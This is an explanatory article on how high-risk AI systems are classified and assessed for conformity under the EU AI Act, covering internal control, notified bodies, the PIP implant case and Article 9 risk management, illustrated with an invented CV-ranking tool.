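# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act, and what testing before sale can show

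## What is a conformity assessment, and which AI systems need one?

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows, before selling a product, that it meets legal requirements. European law has long required one for toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the requirement to AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. Most AI systems are not classified as high-risk, and their makers can sell them without one.

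### The model: European product law

The AI Act follows a scheme that the EU has used for product safety since 1985. Legislators write only the "essential requirements" into the law, in general terms, such as that a toy must not choke a child. European standards bodies then work out the technical detail, such as the dimensions of a small cylinder that no loose part of a toddler's toy may fit inside. The maker can follow the standard or find another way to meet the requirement. Either way, the maker tests the product, keeps the results in a file, signs a declaration that the product conforms, and affixes the CE mark.

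Many products go on sale without any official check. For some riskier products, the maker must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to do assessments. Public authorities, called market surveillance authorities, check products once they are on sale and can order the maker to correct or withdraw them.

The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies with the law, not a seal of quality or a government permit. AI systems carry it too, in digital form when there is no physical packaging to print it on.

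*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the same sequence for AI. The developer puts the finished system through the assessment, registers it in an EU database, signs the declaration and puts it on the market. The authorities then take over surveillance. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again. The older laws deal mostly with physical hazards, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, for which there is no simple physical test.

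### What the assessment covers

In the Act's own definition, the assessment demonstrates whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. The substance of that section is in seven articles:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training and testing must be relevant and representative enough, and the provider must examine them for bias.
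- **Article 11, technical documentation:** a file must demonstrate that the system complies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must log events automatically while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** users must receive instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to supervise the system, override it and stop it.
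- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform well enough for its purpose and withstand errors and attacks.

Most of these requirements concern how the provider builds, documents and supervises the system, and only Article 15 sets a requirement for how well it works.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider must ensure that the assessment is done.

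In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants. Recruiters work down from the top of the list, and applicants below a cut-off are rejected. Together, the employers who buy the tool use it on 200,000 applications a year. The software company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer becomes a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on the tool or makes a substantial modification to it. The same happens if the employer takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and changes its intended purpose to ranking applicants.

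Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for this includes the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to systems with many uses. If a company markets a chatbot as good for everything and its brochure shows a recruiter using it, excluding recruitment in the terms of service will not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. Such guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are the most detailed explanation available of which systems are high-risk.

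### Uses listed in Annex III

Article 6 of the Act contains two routes into the high-risk class. The tool takes the one through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential services and benefits, public and private
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

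Each of these areas covers only a few specific uses, so working in one of the areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. The list of uses is closed, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. In its draft, the European Commission justifies the entry on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers know far more than applicants do. The Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, so it may be hard to tell whether it has put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

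The invented tool closely resembles one of the European Commission's practical examples, a matching and ranking tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a "top 5 candidates" list. The Commission classifies that tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule the ranking. A provider cannot avoid the classification by adding a human to the process, because human oversight does not change what the system is for, and the Act already requires it for high-risk systems.

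Good performance doesn't exempt a system either. A ranking tool that made one mistake in a million applications would still be high-risk, even though a spam filter that lost one email in ten would not be. Fry doubts that "risk" is the right word for some AI technologies, because nobody can calculate how probable or how bad the unwanted outcomes are. This objection seems to carry limited weight against the classification, since a provider can find its tool in Annex III without estimating any probability. It has more force against Article 9, which requires the provider to estimate the risks.

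There is an exemption. Under Article 6(3) a system with a purpose listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk class if it does no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as polishing a text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
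- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It does not have to show separately that the risk is low, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. On this reading, scoring or ranking does not count as a procedural task, and a recommendation about a particular person does not count as preparation. Systems that perform profiling cannot use the exemption at all. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. The invented tool does this, so it could not use the exemption even if its ranking were only a minor input.

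One part of the tool reads the CV and turns it into structured data such as degrees, employers and dates. If that part were sold alone, as software that organises CVs in a searchable database, the Commission would consider it exempt. The draft calls this work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Once the same part feeds a ranking, it loses the exemption, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system. This matters for the example because this part, though its work looks clerical, is where a CV gets misread.

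A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) cautions that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The recruitment examples support this, since the exempt uses are mostly scheduling, acknowledgement emails, checks of professional registers and similar tasks.

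### Products listed in Annex I

The other route is for AI in products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product. For example, diagnostic software that counts as a medical device can qualify as a product, and a control unit in a lift can qualify as a safety component.

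Legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026 because its scope was contentious. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, do not qualify. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose.

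In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function. Software that predicts where the next call will come from to shorten the wait does not, and neither does software that adjusts the motor to save electricity. But the motor software is still a safety component if a malfunction could make the car overshoot the floor dangerously. The Act's definition already covered dangerous failures before 2026, so the amendment probably removes fewer systems than its list of harmless functions suggests. A smaller, clearer change is that a product no longer meets the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

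The same amendment took machinery out of the ordinary procedure by moving it from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act's provisions apply, and its requirements are meant to be applied through the product's own sectoral law. The European Parliament and Council cite the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, and the particular nature of the sector, as reasons for the move.

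A factory robot with an AI safety component will therefore go through the procedure of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements matching the AI Act's to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The level of protection is meant to stay the same, but whether it does in practice will depend on a text the Commission has not yet adopted.

### When the rules apply, and why so late

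The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, replaced both dates.

| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

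So the provider of the invented tool has until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly.

The Parliament and the Council explained the delay in the preamble. The standards meant to set out how providers can comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment. Without those arrangements, a provider that needs an outside assessor may be unable to find one. The Parliament and the Council argued that keeping the original date would have added more in compliance costs than it was worth.

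The standards were indeed late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026 and came out as a draft in May. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, mentions that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause.

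Standards are voluntary, so providers could always comply without them. But a provider without a standard has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a system that ranks CVs, and hope that an authority agrees. The new dates will not move again if the remaining standards are late.

### What counts as a failure

Failure has to be defined before asking what a test of the tool can show. A failure is an output that is wrong by a definition fixed before the test. For the hypothetical tool, the relevant failure is rejecting a qualified applicant because the tool misread the CV. Suppose an applicant lays out a CV in two columns, and the tool reads straight across them and records eight years in a job as eight months. Rejecting that applicant is a failure if they meet the requirements of the vacancy and would have ranked above the cut-off had the tool read the CV correctly.

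Failure has to be defined first because almost any single rejection can be explained away afterwards. The definition is also deliberately narrow. If the tool reads every CV correctly but marks down applicants who took parental leave, that may be unlawful discrimination, and Articles 9 and 10 oblige the provider to look for it. But it does not count as a failure under this definition, and a count of misread CVs will not reveal it.

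The failure rate is the probability of a failure on one case, or per hour or mile for systems that run continuously. Here a case is one application, whether or not the applicant is qualified. With 200,000 applications a year, the tool would wrongly reject about 200 people at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 20 at 1 in 10,000. Only qualified applicants can be wrongly rejected, so their risk is higher than the failure rate. If only a quarter of applicants are qualified, 200 failures among those 50,000 people would give each a 1 in 250 chance of being wrongly rejected.

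## Who carries out the assessment, and what are the steps?

In most cases the provider assesses its own system. Under Article 43 of the Act, the procedure depends on why the system is classed as high-risk, and for seven of the eight areas in Annex III no outside body takes part. Outside assessors are involved mainly for biometric systems and for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

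| System | Procedure | Does a notified body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment or education | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), with standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually |

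### Listed uses and biometrics

The hypothetical CV-ranking tool falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its provider must use internal control. The provider can pay a consultant to review its work, but it cannot choose an official outside assessment, even if its customers want one.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions from physical features or behaviour. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, made at the Commission's request, whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that follow one benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the requirements it covers as met unless someone shows otherwise. Common specifications are technical rules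 that the Commission adopts when suitable standards are lacking.

*Article 43*, a page on the European Commission's online service desk, lists when a provider of a biometric system needs a notified body. The provider needs one if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, only the restricted part needs outside assessment. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

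Providers currently seem unable to meet the condition for internal control. The one standard that the European Parliament counted in October 2026 covers the provider's quality management, but the condition concerns the requirements for the system itself. Unless more standards or common specifications are available by 2 December 2027, every new biometric system will need a notified body. As more come out, more providers will be able to use internal control instead.

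### AI in regulated products

For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product and adds the AI requirements to it. Most of these laws draw on a common set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. In Module A the maker checks its own production, while in Module H a notified body audits the maker's whole quality system.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped which modules are open to which products. They work for the German accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, though the article is not its official view. Their map gives the maker of a safety component for lifts, such as the software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, three options:

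- a notified body examines a specimen of the component, and the maker has a notified body check products at random intervals;
- a notified body examines a specimen and audits the maker's quality checks on finished products;
- a notified body audits the full quality system.

Before the 2026 amendment, the same software could receive quite different scrutiny under these options. A notified body had to examine the AI system's documentation under every option, but it had to audit how the company developed and monitored the software only if the product law required it. Jacobs and colleagues thought this was a serious gap. A system that keeps learning can get worse after the examination, and an opaque system can behave in ways that no single inspection would predict. In both cases, much depends on how the company handles unexpected problems.

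According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Commission's proposal for the amendment would have created the opposite gap. It added the audit of the quality system but dropped the rules on examining and testing the AI system, so under Module H an assessor could have approved a company without looking at its product. The European Parliament and Council adopted neither version. The amended Article 43(3) requires assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality system, and keeps the rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model. This resolves the criticism, which Jacobs and colleagues had completed before the final text existed. In September 2026, the Commission's service desk still displayed the old paragraph, with a notice that it had been amended.

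Some product laws, including the toy directive and the rules for certain boats, let a maker do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended article preserves this option, but only for a maker that has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2. Until those exist, a notified body must assess any toy with a high-risk AI component. It is also unclear how the quality system audit would work for a maker that uses the option, because the provisions that now apply assign the audit to a notified body.

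Under the amendment, a system that falls under both annexes, such as a medical device that also recognises emotions, follows the procedure for the product. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching duties under the AI Act. Some of the Act's requirements may therefore drop out of these assessments, although the overall level of protection may not fall.

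Jacobs and colleagues found another gap, which is still open. The law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even dangerous ones. Since AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment, AI in these devices falls outside the high-risk rules. Their example is custom-made software that informs a diagnosis on which a patient's life may depend. They suspect that legislators did not intend this.

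### Internal control, step by step

The procedure for the CV-ranking tool is short. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* contains an introductory point and three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures by which it develops and monitors its products, complies with Article 17.
2. The provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2.
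3. The provider verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for post-market monitoring, are consistent with the technical documentation.

Suppose the company gives the job to its compliance manager. She first reviews the company's procedures, and might look for a rule on who can approve a new version of the tool. Then she checks the tool's technical documentation against the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If it includes a claim that the tool reads two-column CVs reliably, she has to decide whether the test results support that claim. Finally, she checks whether the company has done what the documents describe, including whether the engineers ran that test on the version about to be sold and whether anyone has set up the channel for employers to report errors.

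The second check is an examination of documents. Annex VI does not require a new test of the tool, or a checker who is independent of the people who built it. The provider also does not have to send the file to an authority for approval. If the engineers never thought of two-column CVs, the file will not mention them, and the manager will notice the omission only if she thinks of such CVs herself.

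Checklists can help with the assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality data sets for training and testing. From the outside, the results of a careful company that spent months on these questions would look much like those of a careless one that spent an afternoon.

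### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII involves far more work. An assessor examines both the provider's organisation and the particular system, and returns after the system has gone on sale. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, another page of the service desk, sets out the sequence:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits the papers on its quality management system and the technical documentation for every AI system covered, and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
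2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision.
3. On a second application, the notified body examines the technical documentation of the system that the provider wants to sell. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
4. The notified body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
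5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.
6. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before it applies for a new assessment.
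7. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits to see whether the provider keeps to its quality system. The provider must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place, and the auditors may test the certified system again.

A notified body examining the file for a camera system that identifies people at a stadium entrance might find that the test photographs show mostly light-skinned faces in daylight. It could then ask for results on darker-skinned faces and at night. If the provider had none, or had run the tests badly, the notified body would have to run them itself. A compliance manager checking her own company's product under Annex VI might well see the need for the same tests, but nobody can make her run them.

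Examining the model only as a last resort probably limits the assessor less than it seems to. A neural network's parameters are millions or billions of numbers, and for most purposes an assessor will learn more by running the system on well-chosen cases, which doesn't require access to the parameters.

The term "adequate" is looser, because Annex VII doesn't specify how many tests an assessor must run or how deep an audit must go. A draft standard, prEN 18285, is meant to help. It covers the types of evidence needed for each requirement and gives assessors guidance on audit depth and sampling, according to *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an overview by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering.

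Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The notified body can extend it within the same limits after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. These time limits don't apply to systems assessed through internal control, which produces no certificate.

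### Declaration, CE mark and registration

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, whichever procedure it has followed. In the declaration, the provider identifies the system, states that it meets the requirements, and lists any harmonised standards used and any notified body that took part. If the system processes personal data, as the CV-ranking tool does, the provider must also state that the system complies with data protection law. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. It must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

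The provider then adds the CE mark. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV-ranking tool's mark has no number because the company did its own assessment.

Providers of Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in the EU database before they sell it. The entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, a copy of the declaration of conformity and, for most uses, the instructions. The public can read most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally. A rejected applicant could look up the tool and perhaps find its accuracy figure in the instructions. The database does not include the test records behind that figure, which are kept in the provider's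 technical documentation.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can permit a system to go on sale for a limited time while its assessment continues, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

### Which bodies may assess AI?

Before an organisation can act as a notified body, a member state's notifying authority must check its independence and competence, designate it, and notify the Commission. Most applicants support their application with an accreditation, in which a national accreditation body attests that they are competent to carry out a particular kind of assessment. An accredited organisation still needs the designation before it can issue certificates under the Act.

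Since the amendment, each designation has a scope defined by codes in a new Annex XIV. There are 22 of them, in three groups:

- eleven codes for the product laws in Section A of Annex I;
- three for biometrics: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition;
- eight for technologies, such as systems that process images, systems that process text, and generative AI.

A body that wanted to assess camera-based door software for lifts would combine the code for lifts with the one for images and video. No code covers recruitment, education or any other area in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, so no organisation could currently obtain a designation to assess the CV-ranking tool.

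Very few bodies appear to have been designated. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in a March 2026 press release that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. This came less than five months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and accreditation is not the same as designation. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not be able to start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the rules for products apply in August 2028.

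The European Parliament and Council dealt with the shortage partly by letting existing notified bodies begin at once. A body already designated under one of the product laws in Section A may also assess the AI requirements if the authorities checked certain points when they designated it, including whether it was independent of providers and whether its staff knew enough about AI. Such bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. To avoid duplicate paperwork, the amendment provides for a single application and a joint examination where the product law has such a procedure.

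According to the preamble, the interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying and does not end the power on that date. Only the article is binding, so a body that applies on time can presumably keep using the power while it waits for a decision. But a manufacturer planning to launch a medical device in the summer of 2028 would be wise to ask its notified body how far the body's own application has progressed.

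The amendment also makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk systems under its supervision. These include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions that include regulated products. They also include systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require an outside assessor, so the new role covers little else. An example would be an emotion recognition system that a company built on its own general-purpose model.

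The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office will not do it itself. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. If the CV-ranking tool ran on a model from the same software company, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would still carry out the conformity assessment.

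### Should providers assess themselves?

Internal control has drawn objections since the Commission's first draft of the Act. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that, under that draft, nearly all providers of systems with listed uses would assess their own systems, and biometric providers could do the same once harmonised standards existed. In their view, the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. The final Act kept this arrangement.

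The association of the German TÜV companies, which test and certify products, also commented on the draft in 2021. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the association's paper was among those that warned that products that had never needed outside assessment might become more dangerous with AI inside. TÜV companies sell outside assessments, so they gain if the law requires more of them. That is a reason to look for arguments that don't depend on their word, though it doesn't refute their concern.

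Jacobs and colleagues object to Annex VI partly because no third party takes part, and partly because the check happens only once. Under Annex VII, an auditor returns to see whether the company follows its own procedures, but Annex VI has no equivalent. The provider of the CV-ranking tool must still monitor it after sale, but unless an authority takes an interest, no outsider will check whether anyone reads the complaints. The lack of later outside checks seems a stronger objection than the suspicion that providers will lie, because a company can be honest in its first assessment and then lose the people who understood the test data.

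Legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2024 Act that it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", mainly because professional certifiers' experience was with product safety, and systems such as hiring tools posed different kinds of risk. The provider knows its system and has the training data and the engineers, so it can investigate in an hour a strange result that might take an outsider weeks.

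DEKRA's announcement gives this argument some support, since even the first accreditation for biometrics came only in 2026. But the argument becomes weaker as assessors gain experience. Knowledge of the system also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the engineers who know best where the tool misreads CVs work for the company that loses money if the launch is late.

A second reply is that the arrangement can change without a new law. Under Article 43(6), the European Commission can extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the uses in points 2 to 8. It must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months. The Commission would presumably also have to add codes to Annex XIV, which it can do in the same way.

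How reassuring this is depends on the evidence the Commission will have. Internal control for listed uses starts in December 2027, and failures may take years to come to light. An investigation follows when a badly designed lift injures someone, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects will usually have no idea that anything went wrong. The Commission could therefore take a low number of complaints as a sign that internal control works, when it might only mean that nobody noticed the failures.

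Defenders of internal control also rely on market surveillance authorities, which can demand the file, test the product and order it off the market. A provider that expects these checks has a reason to do its assessment properly. The weak point is that the authorities act once the system is in use, when employers are already putting 200,000 applications a year through the invented tool.

### The PIP implants and the limits of outside assessment

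Outside assessment can also fail. The best-known case in European product law is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years the company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark, and PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory regularly.

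TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants examined. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud, since a factory that buys too little medical gel for the number of implants it sells must be filling them with something else. The French health authority uncovered the fraud during an inspection in 2010.

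Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation, and the German courts referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017, the Court ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive then in force to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. However, it had to take all the necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law determined whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed to meet its obligations.

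The case gives only limited support to defenders of internal control. The notified body's audits failed to catch a fraud that an authority's inspection later found. But the inspection came years after the first faulty implants, and a company assessing itself would hardly have exposed its own fraud sooner. The case does show that an outside audit is worth little if the auditor takes the manufacturer's papers as a true description of the product. Jacobs and colleagues mention a related worry in the literature on the AI Act, that assessors are private bodies under contract with the companies they assess.

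Annex VII avoids part of the problem. A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own, and it can test the system again during later audits. But the European Commission's text of Annex VII provides only for periodic audits, while the EU's newer medical devices law prescribes unannounced ones. Software also makes PIP's kind of substitution easier, because a company can replace a model overnight without buying anything. If outside assessment reached the CV-ranking tool, an assessor reading the file could ask why the test contained no two-column CVs, but would have to examine the version on sale to find out whether employers were using the one described in the file.

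## How is the risk management file meant to work?

A company will test its CV-ranking tool on two-column layouts only if someone there has thought of them. Legislators wrote Article 9 of the AI Act to make providers think of such cases. The provider must look for ways its system could harm people, reduce the danger, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process when something changes. It must also write all of this down. The Act has no special name for these records, but makers of medical devices, who have kept similar ones for decades, call theirs a risk management file, and the name suits AI systems too.

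### The cycle in Article 9

The July 2026 amendment delayed Article 9 without changing its wording. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online service desk, sets out four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system serves its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
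3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in data collected after sale.
4. It adopts measures against the risks.

The provider then judges whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after these measures, is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider repeats the process. The process must continue for as long as the system is in use, with regular reviews, but the Act sets no interval for them. The minimum seems to be one round while the design is still easy to change and another just before release.

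Everything else in the file depends on identifying the risks, and the Act prescribes no method for doing so. The company behind the CV-ranking tool might have an engineer, a recruiter and a discrimination lawyer spend a day listing possible problems, such as misread layouts, foreign degrees that the tool doesn't recognise and career breaks that it treats as idleness. They could then search complaints about earlier versions and public databases of AI incidents. Early legal commentary on the draft Act took "known" risks to include anything a company could discover with reasonable effort, so that nobody could escape the duty by not looking. It also suggested that providers should have to try harder to foresee more serious harms. That rule is sensible, but a provider still has to guess when it may stop looking.

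The provider estimates each risk using the Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The provider must also consider misuse that it can reasonably expect. For example, the instructions for the CV-ranking tool might tell recruiters to look at applicants near the cut-off before rejecting them. A recruiter with 300 applications to get through in an afternoon may well skip this step, and the provider has to allow for that.

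Read literally, step four requires measures only for the risks identified in step one, which covers intended use. A provider could therefore argue that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not address them. The argument probably fails, because Article 9(5) separately calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps.

### Which risks the provider has to deal with

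Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed this limit during the negotiations.

The software company can do little to help good applicants who lose out because an employer demands ten years' experience for a junior post. But if an employer sets the cut-off so high that small reading errors decide who gets an interview, the company can build in a warning or explain the problem in the instructions. Since providing information counts as a way of reducing risk, the article will cover nearly all the dangers that the tool itself creates.

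Taken literally, the limit would exclude from the analysis any danger that no design or information could reasonably reduce, even though such a danger might be the best reason not to sell the system. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. A cautious provider would record the danger anyway and consider it when judging the system as a whole.

Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This matters for the CV-ranking tool if employers use it to choose apprentices, because a 16-year-old's CV contains little of what the tool was built to look for.

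### Design first, warnings last

Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them.

Product safety engineers have long worked in this order. They put a guard over a saw blade before relying on a warning sticker, because the guard still protects a tired worker who has forgotten the safety course. For the CV-ranking tool, the equivalent of the guard is software that recognises columns. A control measure comes next, and might hold back any CV whose dates make no sense so that a recruiter reads it. A line in the manual about unusual layouts comes last, because it helps only if somebody remembers it at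 the right moment.

The provider must take account of what deployers are likely to know. A large employer may have staff who understand what a ranking score means, but the owner of a small bakery who does the hiring may not.

One measure can also make another less effective, and Article 9(4) requires providers to consider their combined effect. Suppose the company sets the tool to hold back every CV whose reading is even slightly uncertain. Misreadings fall, but recruiters get so many extra CVs that they start to skim them, which weakens human oversight.

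### What is an acceptable risk?

The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". That wording doesn't specify who judges. Under internal control, the provider does, at least until an authority disagrees.

Article 9 also doesn't set a standard for the judgement. Suppose the company expects that, even after all its measures, up to 20 qualified applicants a year will lose their chance of an interview because the tool misreads their two-column CVs. The company could argue that tired recruiters misread CVs too, perhaps more often. An applicant could reply that recruiters make different mistakes at different employers, whereas the tool will misread the same CV everywhere. Both comparisons are reasonable, and Article 9 doesn't specify which to use.

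The early commentary on the draft treated Article 9 as covering the risks that can remain after a provider meets the Act's other requirements. The provider has to find and reduce those risks as well. The commentary took its definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, and concluded that a provider must abandon a system if it cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

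Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reaches the same conclusion from the final text and offers a test for how far a company must reduce risk. The test comes from safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On this reading, a company can comply even though some risk remains.

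Under this test, the company should probably buy a second text reader if it would save five of the 20 applicants for €30,000 a year, but it could stop if saving one more applicant would cost €5 million. Article 9(5) is worded more strictly, since it refers to what is technically feasible and doesn't mention cost. The Commission's original draft was stricter still, with the wording "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino used reasonableness to decide how much risk management is enough.

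Teichmann's reading seems more workable. Engineers can nearly always build one more check, so a duty limited only by feasibility would have no clear end. The Act's text also gives Teichmann's reading some support, because Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give an applicant's lost chance. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act contains no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

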